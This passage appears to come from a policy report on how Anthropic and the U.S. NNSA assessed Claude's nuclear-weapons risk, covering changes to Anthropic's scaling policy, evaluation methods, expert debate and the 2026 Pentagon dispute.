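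Anthropic has since sought more expertise of its own. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These analysts could make the first review of a flagged conversation more reliable, though they would still need NNSA for any question that depended on classified information.

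It is uncertain how much NNSA's secret knowledge improved the classifier. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has reported comparing it with one built from public sources, although this would be fairly easy to do. University physicists and arms control specialists could list warning signs from the open literature, and Anthropic could build a second classifier from that list and run both on the same prompts. NNSA would have to write the prompts, since outsiders could not know what their own list had missed. If the two classifiers did equally well, the main benefit of NNSA's list would have been confidence that nothing important was missing.

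## What developers could test without government secrets

A developer can test part of its models' nuclear risk without a security clearance. It can pay physicists to write exam questions from open textbooks, count how often the model refuses to help design a bomb, and ask radiation safety specialists to grade its advice on dirty bombs. In the system cards for its Opus models from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic reported no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and left the subject to NNSA's secret tests. Secrecy law made only some in-house tests risky, so it can't fully explain why Anthropic reported none.

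Anthropic published enough about biology for outsiders to compare how it treated biological and nuclear weapons under the same rules. Its record is not evidence of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon tested or found, because each company writes its own safety policy.

### Biology scores and missing nuclear ones

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear section, but its biology results give an idea of what one could have contained. Anthropic named the outside organisations that helped build its biological tests, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic had said anything above 0.80 would be notable. It scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test, on which human experts had averaged 0.221. Specialists also rated the model's help on a published scale from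 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide), and the biologists' median rating was 2.

Nuclear tests do not seem to have returned in later cards. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, against its chemical and biological thresholds. For the November models, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of their system card, has a heading for biological threats but none for nuclear ones. The review concentrates on what was new, so the missing heading is only weak evidence about the card itself.

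Mowshowitz had numbers to dispute on biology, but a critic would have none on nuclear risk. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher biological threshold but complained that nobody outside knew what number would have crossed it.

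### How nuclear weapons left the safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one group. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online post, quotes the threshold from the October 2024 version. A model would cross it by significantly helping people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy any of these weapons. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The hypothetical attackers had money and up to a year, but started without specialist expertise.

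This comparison suits some weapons better than others. Livermore's three physicists took almost three years just to design a bomb. An untrained person who had one year and also had to find the plutonium would almost certainly fail with or without a chatbot. A model could therefore explain weapons physics very well and still show very little uplift by this measure.

A small change of wording made the threshold even harder to meet. By May 2025, the Opus 4 card described it as helping people create or obtain such weapons *and* deploy them. The earlier wording had "or" in place of that "and", so help with one stage could have been enough. The new wording requires the model's help to carry the user all the way to an attack, which for a nuclear weapon includes getting the material. The policy's changelog does not mention the difference, so Anthropic may not have intended to change the threshold.

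That changelog, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), does record two other changes from the spring of 2025. In March the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. This threshold suits nuclear weapons better, since only states have ever built them. In May the company narrowed the list of insiders it had to protect its models against. It explained that the danger at the lower weapons threshold came from many people using an unguarded model, more probably through a general way around the safeguards than through theft.

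That picture fits nuclear risk poorly, because a thousand more people who understood bomb physics would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium from the same few guarded stocks. It is sensible for biological risk, where each additional user is another chance that somebody succeeds.

When Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds in February 2026, it kept the lower threshold in nearly the same words but limited it to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It replaced the threshold for state programmes with one for new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had issued a corrected Opus 4.6 system card that still grouped all four kinds of weapon together.

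Under the previous policy, as Anthropic explained it, the company had to strengthen its protections when a model crossed a capability threshold. If NNSA had found that Claude could significantly help an amateur with a nuclear weapon, that finding alone should have triggered stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, the same finding crosses no weapons threshold. Anthropic could still respond to it, and its separate compliance framework covers nuclear threats, but its main safety policy no longer specifies a response.

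Another part of version 3.0 might still cover nuclear weapons. One threshold concerns AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic gives weapons development and energy as examples, so a model that could do much of the work of Los Alamos would presumably qualify. But the company decided to test only for the automation of AI research for now. The threshold is also far above the level at which a model might help a terrorist group or a small state.

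Neither the policy nor its changelog gives a reason for dropping the two kinds of weapon. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a company post, in which Anthropic (2026) says the revision is meant to reinforce what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic argues at greater length in the policy that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That argument explains why the company made fewer unconditional promises, but it has no bearing on which weapons belong on the list.

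The closest thing to a reason is a remark in the introduction that Anthropic wanted the policy to focus on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and would meet its legal obligations in other documents. If this applies to nuclear weapons, Anthropic had come to treat them as a legal obligation rather than a priority.

They do not seem to have returned since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* summarised the risks covered in Anthropic's report as autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

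### Secrecy, priorities and reliance on NNSA

People without security clearances could judge most advice about dirty bombs, so secrecy, which Anthropic gave as its reason for going to NNSA, is a poor reason to have no radiological tests.

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because chemistry has no equivalent of Restricted Data. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own either. It wrote that it was prioritizing biology and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. In February 2026 Anthropic still ran none, although it monitored for chemical misuse. By September, it had a panel that included chemistry experts rating Mythos 5.1 on the same scales the biologists used.

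The company left chemical weapons out of its own testing for at least nine months, although no secrecy law prevented it from including them. Once it wanted ratings, it found people to provide them. Testing for dirty bombs looks similar, unlike testing for nuclear weapons design.

NNSA's involvement made it easier for Anthropic to do nothing in-house about nuclear risk, but didn't require it. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it depended on partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments. In biology, though, government testing supplemented the company's own work. The Opus 4.6 card lists red teaming with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation alongside Anthropic's own trials.

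The remaining explanation is priority. In both cards, Anthropic said that it focused mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. This focus is defensible because a pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released, and making one doesn't require plutonium. Working on nuclear exam questions would also leave staff less time for virology. A dirty bomb would contaminate part of a city, which falls well short of the existential threats and destabilisation of global systems that Anthropic gives as examples of catastrophic risk.

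A crude nuclear bomb is harder to dismiss because it could kill tens of thousands of people, and a government that blamed the wrong country might start a war. The argument for ranking it below biological weapons depends on an attack being unlikely because fissile material is hard to get. That argument is much weaker for a state that already has the material, and the threshold Anthropic removed was the one for state programmes.

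Anthropic probably did no nuclear or radiological tests of its own mainly because it considered them a low priority. That doesn't show the priority was right, because a company can rank a risk low without measuring it. By early 2026, NNSA may have told Anthropic that Claude was little help with nuclear weapons, which would have been a good reason to drop the threshold. It may also have told the company something more worrying. Even a few public tests would have let outsiders roughly check how much Claude could help.

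### What exams and refusal tests can measure

An exam would have been the cheapest of these tests, and Anthropic had already commissioned one on biological weapons. Biosecurity staff at Deloitte wrote its 33 questions. Three groups answered them in summer 2024: people with general science degrees, people with degrees in the field, and people with doctorates in it. Outside specialists graded the answers by hand. Anthropic's threshold was matching or beating the experts on at least 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, and two older models had beaten them on 18. Anthropic warned that hand grading made the scores unreliable, which may be why Opus 4, the stronger model, did slightly worse.

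A company could write a test of nuclear knowledge from university textbooks and reactor manuals, then compare a model's scores with those of physics graduates and nuclear engineers. This would be what Anthropic calls a rule-out evaluation, meant to establish that a model falls below some level of ability. A model that can't solve a second-year problem about chain reactions is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but solving it would show only that the model has knowledge shared by thousands of harmless engineers.

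Exams of this kind therefore stop being informative once models do well on them, which happened early in virology. Anthropic considered its multiple-choice virology test saturated by May 2025, since even the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had beaten the human experts. A nuclear physics exam would hardly stay informative for longer. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, so it would presumably pass a test on reactors. A nuclear exam would have been most useful in 2023 or 2024, when models could still have scored badly.

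Refusals are also fairly easy to test, because a grader doesn't need to know physics to tell whether a user is asking how to build a bomb or whether the model has declined. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and "deadly weapons", and found 98.43 per cent (±0.30 points) of the responses harmless. It also ran harmless requests on sensitive subjects to check whether the model refused too often. A nuclear test set could mix requests for weapons help with questions from reactor students, radiotherapy patients and people who live near a power plant.

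A good result on such a test would be useful, but the test would measure the public product, not what the model knows. To measure the model's knowledge, testers need a version without the training to refuse. A company can give that version to its own staff more easily than to anyone else, so the developer is better placed than NNSA to do this part of nuclear testing.

For nuclear risk, the failures in the Opus 4 test matter more than the success rate. Most of the harmful responses came when the model failed to detect subtle harmful intent in a request and tried to help. A grader can miss it too. Suppose a user asks ten routine questions about metals, one of which matters a great deal to a weapon designer. A grader without classified knowledge will mark all ten as harmless, and the model will get full marks for answering them.

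### Harmless substitutes for dangerous work

Developers can also test for dangerous skills by setting a harmless task that requires similar skills. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group asked teams to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team had 16 hours and combined biologists with people skilled in using language models. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists.

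The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model let generalists make up most of the difference in expertise, though specialists still noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Five teams are too few to prove much, and the participants, who had just spent 16 hours using the model, may have overrated how much they needed it.

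A nuclear exercise could work similarly. Teams of ordinary physicists and teams of reactor specialists could each analyse an imaginary accident or plan the clean-up of a contaminated site, with and without the model. Nobody would need a clearance, and the test would address how far a model can replace scarce talent, a question the Livermore experiment left open. It would still depend on the assumption that the harmless task resembles the dangerous one. Biologists can debate that resemblance in public, but for nuclear weapons only people who have done both kinds of work could say how close it is, and they may not be free to explain their answer.

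### Whether an answer removes a real obstacle

Developers most need to know whether a model's answer gets an attacker past something that would otherwise have stopped them. Anthropic now bases its higher weapons threshold on this idea. In the September 2026 card, it assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model could not, because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch.

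Before asking the same question about nuclear weapons, a developer would have to establish that expertise is the main barrier. It probably isn't for a terrorist group, and the developer can conclude that from public sources. But a country with its own plutonium might be stuck on a problem that three good physicists can't solve, and only someone who knows how other countries solved it could say whether Claude's advice would help.

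Anthropic's published scale shows roughly where an uncleared grader would run out of knowledge. Anyone with access to a public library can recognise a 0. An experienced nuclear engineer could award a 1, which is for a summary of the published record such as a junior specialist might write, and probably a 2, which is for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. A 3 is for guidance as good as a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 is for crucial insights that few experts could provide. To award a 3 or a 4 to an answer about a weapon, the grader would have to know what the specialists know, and much of that is classified. An uncleared grader might give a 2 to an answer that deserves a 4, or be impressed by one that any weapons designer would recognise as nonsense.

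On some questions about weapons, testers without classified knowledge are quite likely to mistake a model's confident error for a dangerous ability. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. The model also produced optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily changed its mind. Users who knew the subject caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. Testers without classified knowledge would sometimes know too little to catch such errors reliably.

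Reliable grading is difficult in biology too, even though most of the literature is open. Anthropic tests whether a model can design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of the ten viruses. Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic grader might reject some designs that would work and pass others that would not, and it plans to retire the test. If specialists with open journals can't reliably grade virus designs, a company working from nuclear textbooks is unlikely to be able to grade bomb designs.

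## What nuclear experts and critics concluded

The nuclear specialists who studied AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly thought that a chatbot would do little to help a terrorist group build a nuclear bomb, because the group would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They were more concerned that a model could help someone planning to steal that material or sabotage a power plant. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questioned whether the models had the abilities that NNSA and Anthropic were guarding against.

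### The 2025 workshops

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, funded a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Austria's foreign ministry and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, set up the Vienna Center in 2010. In the center's account of the project, Case Lackner and Kara describe two virtual meetings between AI companies and nuclear security experts, in July and October, and further consultations with both groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 30, 2026) also mentions in-person meetings. Neither account lists the participants, so readers can't tell whether any of them had designed nuclear weapons or held a security clearance.

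The experts excluded weapons design from the start because it would have required classified information. The workshops therefore provide no evidence about whether a model could help someone design a bomb.

The participants repeatedly identified the two worst outcomes as the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that a group might be able to use in a bomb, and sabotage of a nuclear facility that seriously harms people and the environment. For theft, they concentrated on Category I material, the most sensitive class in the international convention on protecting nuclear material. For sabotage, they used a standard that each state sets for itself, generally a release large enough to harm people outside the site. To keep the project manageable, Case Lackner and Kara left out the strong radioactive sources that a thief might want for a dirty bomb, although they thought the same question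 arose for the buildings that house those sources.

The experts identified three abilities of AI models that might weaken existing security. A model could combine scattered public information to infer a facility's weak points, help an attacker develop and refine a plan, and write convincing false messages to deceive staff or recruit an insider. The Forum called this list preliminary and described AI as an accelerant of existing threats. Case Lackner and Kara likewise expected models to help attackers choose weaker targets more than to give them new ways of attacking. At the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still have to get inside.

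These abilities would also help someone attack other targets, such as a dam. This makes testing easier, because a developer's general tests of hacking or persuasion cover part of the nuclear risk, but the risk can also grow without any progress in nuclear knowledge. The experts had mentioned that a model's ability to write code could help with cyberattacks on nuclear facilities. Six months after their last meeting, Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Plants disconnect critical control systems from outside networks, which limits what a remote hacker could do, but their ordinary office computers hold sensitive documents.

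Because getting the material is the main obstacle for an attacker, the Forum suggested that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may make more sense than focusing on what AI models can do. Case Lackner and Kara also expected the responsibility to fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community.

This conclusion suits the companies behind the Forum because it gives most of the work to others, but there is a good argument for it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. A nuclear site therefore has to withstand attackers who have a model without safeguards, whatever Anthropic does with Claude.

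The argument about material is convincing for theft and bombs, but it doesn't cover sabotage. A saboteur doesn't need to obtain nuclear material because the reactor already contains it. The obstacles to sabotage are guards, barriers and a lack of information about the plant, and a model might supply some of that information.

### What operators and regulators know

Weapons laboratories hold only part of the information that developers lack. Plant operators and regulators hold much of the rest, which concerns the security of particular plants.

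Suppose a model reads a plant's licence application, court papers and a few satellite pictures, and concludes that a vital piece of equipment is in a certain building. A tester at an AI company can't tell whether this is right, and a weapons physicist at Los Alamos probably couldn't either. The plant's operator would know, but has good reason not to confirm it to an outsider. The regulator knows what kind of attack the plant must withstand, which helps in judging whether the answer would be useful to an attacker.

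Case Lackner and Kara thought AI safeguards could not realistically block every route to misuse, because nuclear facilities vary so much and are often secretive. A national regulator could still take an approach similar to NNSA's and list warning signs based on features that many plants share. The list would miss the peculiarities of individual plants, but it could be general enough for the regulator to give to a company.

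The nuclear sector could also publish less. Its openness used to carry less risk because people often had to request documents about a plant and work through them by hand. The Forum urged the sector to consider how others might collect and combine what it releases, and Case Lackner and Kara thought that states might need to discuss how much to make public. Withholding documents would make it harder for people who live near a plant to judge whether it is safe, and it would do little about the documents already online.

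Official guidance changes much more slowly than AI models do. The International Atomic Energy Agency is updating its nuclear security recommendations for the first time in more than a decade, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026). The previous update came before chatbots like Claude existed.

National rules could also become looser. In a report on initiatives to "fast-track" nuclear projects, Guerra and Khlaaf examine policies that would lower long-established standards for safety and risk analysis, and assess how these policies would affect safety, plant security and the spread of nuclear weapons. Weaker regulation would make it harder for nuclear plants to provide most of the protection against attackers with AI.

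### Whether chatbots add nuclear risk

Khlaaf's main objection, that NNSA and Anthropic assume abilities the models lack, rests on the absence of nuclear secrets from the training data.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, also emphasise the lack of data. Their year-long study, funded by a Pentagon agency, covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. They interviewed experts, surveyed them about each stage of weapons development, and held a workshop with people from government, universities and industry. Because they considered much of the published literature speculative, they gave priority to experts who advise or support government decision-makers.

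The experts summed up AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI could help a weapons programme design components, run simulations and manage its supply chain, and it might reduce the knowledge needed for some parts of the design. It could not produce plutonium or enriched uranium or replace hands-on experience, and it would not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a programme. States with their own specialists and classified data stood to gain the most, because they could build custom models. Terrorist groups and less capable states would have to rely on public chatbots and commercial software. Many of the experts thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice.

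The argument about data is the weakest part of the sceptical case, because Livermore's physicists designed a credible weapon from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes another example. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Officials evidently did not think that a design from public sources was harmless, though their decision does not prove that the weapon would have worked, since the Atomic Energy Act does not require a design to work for it to be classified.

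The argument about practical skill is stronger, but it applies mainly to the least capable users. A person who doesn't know what enrichment means will not build a bomb with a chatbot's help, but a group that has two good engineers and lacks a physicist might benefit much more from it.

Anthropic's reply to such doubts concerns future models, so it didn't need to show that the Claude of 2025 was dangerous. When it announced the classifier, Anthropic wrote that as models become more capable, it has to watch closely whether they could give users dangerous technical knowledge. The time it takes to build a safeguard supports this reasoning. About 16 months passed between NNSA's first tests and the announcement, and a company that waited for proof of danger before starting would have been selling a dangerous model for much of that time.

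An argument about future risks can justify almost any precaution unless someone checks it later. Anthropic gave a timeframe for one of its warnings. In an October 2024 passage that Princeton CITP quotes, Anthropic said it had warned about a year earlier that models might pose real risks within two to three years, through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added that these risks were now substantially closer. That period ended around October 2026.

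Mythos Preview showed that the warning was right about cyberattacks, and Claude Opus 4.6's test results suggest it was at least close to right about biology. Outsiders have no result to compare with the warning about nuclear weapons.

Progress in AI has also made some of the sceptics' assumptions outdated. Bajema and Zarka wrote that AI's role in weapons development could expand dramatically if models eventually mastered the basic laws of physics, biology and chemistry. They added that models might begin to advance science on their own, which would reduce the need for hands-on expertise faster. Anthropic's newest model solved open problems about black holes. It has not mastered every field of physics that a weapon requires, but it can probably follow the published literature on bombs.

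Their warning about unreliable answers has held up better. In 2025 they expected non-experts to struggle to tell a chatbot's accurate guidance from its plausible errors. A year later, reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 still found calculations that were off by a factor of ten, and users who knew the subject caught more of the mistakes.

By late 2026, Khlaaf's objection was hard to defend as a general claim that models lack relevant ability. It was still reasonable for truly secret facts that a model could not work out for itself. The better reason to doubt that chatbots add much nuclear risk is the shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium, which would remain even if models got better at physics.

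### Private companies and government secrets

Khlaaf also objected to giving private companies access to sensitive government data. This objection would matter even if she were wrong about the models' abilities.

NNSA and Anthropic's arrangement addresses much of this concern, because Anthropic was not supposed to receive any secrets. The list of warning signs is still sensitive, though. An employee could take it to a rival, and a hacker could steal it from a company server more easily than from a top-secret network. If NNSA gave similar lists to five developers, it would have to worry about security at all of them.

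The most dangerous way to share secrets would be to train a model on them. Bajema and Zarka explain that a general model performs better in a specialised field when its developers retrain it on carefully selected data from that field. A model trained on weapons data might gain the abilities that Khlaaf says current models lack, and someone who stole it could then use them. NNSA and Anthropic have not described any such training, and questioning Claude doesn't by itself change the model.

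Khlaaf's objection is stronger against some of the proposals for wider cooperation. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings where AI developers and nuclear security experts could share sensitive information without attribution. People would probably speak more freely there than in official meetings, but it would also be harder to establish who had disclosed what. NNSA had to clear a written list before Anthropic could see it, whereas informal remarks would not be reviewed beforehand.

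### The weapons that worry other experts more

Other experts on AI and terrorism have paid more attention to biological and chemical weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, a list that does not include nuclear attacks. Herzog and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that several developers had restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

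TIME noted that AI developers had publicly committed to reducing the risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, while Britain's 2025 defence review gave priority to chemical and biological defence. So far, though, the published evidence of danger is mostly about biology.

Part of the difference must be real, since pathogens, unlike plutonium, can multiply. But part of it may come from which evidence is public. Developers publish biology results that experts can cite, while NNSA keeps its results secret, and there are few academic studies of language models and the spread of nuclear weapons to cite instead.

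Bajema and Zarka warned that the focus on biology could lead officials to neglect nuclear and chemical risks. However, the nuclear danger they emphasised was that governments would use AI in early warning and targeting, which could escalate a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington, where this was also the main subject. Nuclear experts' attention to AI is therefore a poor measure of how much they fear that terrorists will use chatbots.

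### How much weight expert opinion can bear

Experts with clearances may know whether a model's answer would help build a weapon but often can't explain why, and experts who are free to explain their reasons may not know the decisive facts. Bajema used to work at NNSA and the Pentagon, and some of the people the two authors consulted probably had clearances. But an expert who based an opinion on a classified fact could not have let them print that fact, so readers can't tell how much of the consensus depends on classified information.

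Readers without security clearance can assess some conclusions more easily than others. Anyone can follow the argument that a terrorist group can't make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the experts. But the conclusion that AI would not significantly reduce the cost and risk of a state's weapons programme depends on where such programmes stall, for how long, and what gets them moving again. The best evidence on these points is probably classified, so uncleared readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

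The experts' agreement is also less independent than it looks. The James Martin Center, where Bajema works, helped found the Vienna Center, which hosted both the Forum's workshops and Bajema and Zarka's study. The James Martin Center also convened the meeting that Herzog and colleagues describe, held at Asilomar in California in April 2026. More than 100 people attended, including some from the national laboratories and the AI industry. But several reports from one network of institutions should count for less than the same number from groups that had never worked together.

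Experts in nuclear weapons can misjudge AI. Participants at the Washington meeting observed that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations and policymakers often don't know in enough detail what current models can do. Bajema and Zarka feared that nuclear experts would become complacent because their field changes slowly. A weapons designer who last tried a chatbot in 2024 might be right about every physical obstacle but badly underestimate how much current models could help a user with the calculations.

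Herzog and colleagues argued that AI companies may be the first to notice a new ability, but that weapons experts have to judge whether it creates a concrete danger. They called for a standing forum where the two groups could decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The forum would help with misunderstandings between them, but members with security clearances still could not tell the others everything they knew.

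Experts could make their opinions easier to check by predicting something that others can observe later. The Belfer Center paper ends with nine such predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, though none of them has to come true soon to be right. Cleared nuclear experts could make predictions more often by recording, before each round of NNSA's tests, how well they expect the new model to do, without giving reasons. After several years, NNSA could publish how often they had been right, so outsiders could learn something about the experts' judgement without seeing any model's score.

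## Whether the arrangement spread and lasted

Anthropic wanted other AI companies to copy its work with NNSA, but it is unclear whether any did. In February 2026, six months after Anthropic announced the classifier, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology because of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, which was unrelated to the NNSA work. The order covered the Energy Department, including NNSA.

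### The offer to other companies

In August 2025 Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build similar safeguards with NNSA. It made the resources available to other leading companies "if they choose", and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

A competent team with the list of warning signs and some example prompts could probably have a similar classifier running within weeks, but getting the list may be harder. NNSA wrote it so that Anthropic's staff could read it, but Anthropic may not have been free to share it. A rival would probably have to ask the agency, which would have to trust the rival to protect the list. The offer was also of little use for models whose weights anyone can download, because those conversations don't pass through a classifier on the developer's servers.

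Outsiders would have trouble telling whether another company had accepted Anthropic's offer. A developer could use NNSA's indicators without announcing it, and might prefer to keep quiet so that people trying to misuse its model don't learn what to avoid. Five months after the offer, the Forum itself proposed a different approach, in which developers would avoid classified weapons questions and work on the security of materials and facilities. It did not reject classifiers, but it may not have expected most of its members to repeat what Anthropic had done.

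In system cards from early 2025, OpenAI had already reported its models' scores on multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering. It said that using no classified information or Restricted Data limited how much of the path to a weapon it could assess. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the main categories in its safety policy to a group it was still researching. Anthropic dropped the same risks from its thresholds ten months later.

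NNSA's knowledge could also have reached OpenAI's models through the government's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models for national security risks before release, according to Axios. The institute later led a task force that included the Energy Department. The agreement alone doesn't establish that anyone questioned OpenAI's models about nuclear weapons.

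### Using a model and testing it

Most agreements between AI companies and the national laboratories are about using models for research, but they are easy to mistake for safety testing agreements. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the purpose as speeding up national security research.

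OpenAI said that some of this research would focus on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised to review such uses selectively and to have researchers with security clearances advise on AI safety. This is a kind of nuclear safety work, and the researchers may learn a good deal from it, but their job was to help a laboratory use a model safely. NNSA's testers were trying to find out whether a stranger could use Claude to build a bomb, and OpenAI's announcement didn't commit anyone to test its models for that.

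A test at a weapons laboratory may concern something other than weapons. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a test of how well a model could help people with ordinary tasks in a biology laboratory.

Anthropic had agreements both to develop safeguards and to supply Claude. According to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*, Livermore opened Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, for research that included nuclear deterrence. Anthropic later announced a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department that could affect all 17 national laboratories, and listed both the nuclear classifier and the Livermore rollout as past projects.

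The two kinds of work can conflict. A weapons physicist at Livermore asks many of the questions that the nuclear classifier is supposed to flag. The laboratory needs a model that will answer them, while NNSA's testers would want the public version to refuse. Anthropic can address this by supplying different versions, and it already makes "Claude Gov" models that refuse less often for national security agencies. A conflict of interest would be harder to fix. If the Energy Department came to rely on Claude every day, its officials might be more reluctant to conclude that Claude was dangerous.

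NNSA has also been building computer systems that could make testing easier. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, run with Amazon, that was the first approved across the agency's sites for Restricted Data at the Secret level. Its stated uses are engineering, simulation, data analysis and the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, and the announcement does not mention safety testing. But installing each new model in a classified environment was one of the slow parts of the original tests, so a shared system might let NNSA test several developers' models with less work.

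### Britain, France and China

Britain has both of the institutions it would need for similar tests. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and its Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and builds the country's warheads. The institute has had unusually good access to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of its models, from ones with no safeguards to ones with full safeguards. Both could test classifiers before release and see their scores, and at critical times both were in touch with Anthropic every day.

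NNSA may have had similar access, but neither side has described it in such detail. Anthropic's account of the British and American testing covers its general safeguards and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to study. It also named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner. Neither Anthropic's account nor the government's announcement establishes whether the Atomic Weapons Establishment is involved.

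Britain would be the most natural source of a second opinion on NNSA's verdicts, because the United States already shares weapons design information with it. It would be less useful as a substitute if NNSA withdrew, because British experts would presumably need American permission to base advice to a company on American secrets.

In France, the Atomic Energy Commission designs the warheads, but the national institute for evaluating AI, which the government founded in early 2025, links four other public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency. Testing AI models for nuclear risks would therefore need cooperation between institutions, as it did in the United States. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that models could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so Chinese officials have at least considered the problem. The warning is not evidence that the country's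 weapons designers have tested a model.

These countries have announced nothing comparable, but they may be doing similar work without disclosing it. The American tests are public only because Anthropic and NNSA chose to disclose them, and a state-run laboratory testing a domestic company's model would have little reason to do the same.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for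 NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the dispute reached a critical point over whether, in a hypothetical nuclear attack, the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile headed for the United States.

On February 27, 2026, Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that needed time to replace it, like the Pentagon, up to six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and the Pentagon had never before applied it to an American company.

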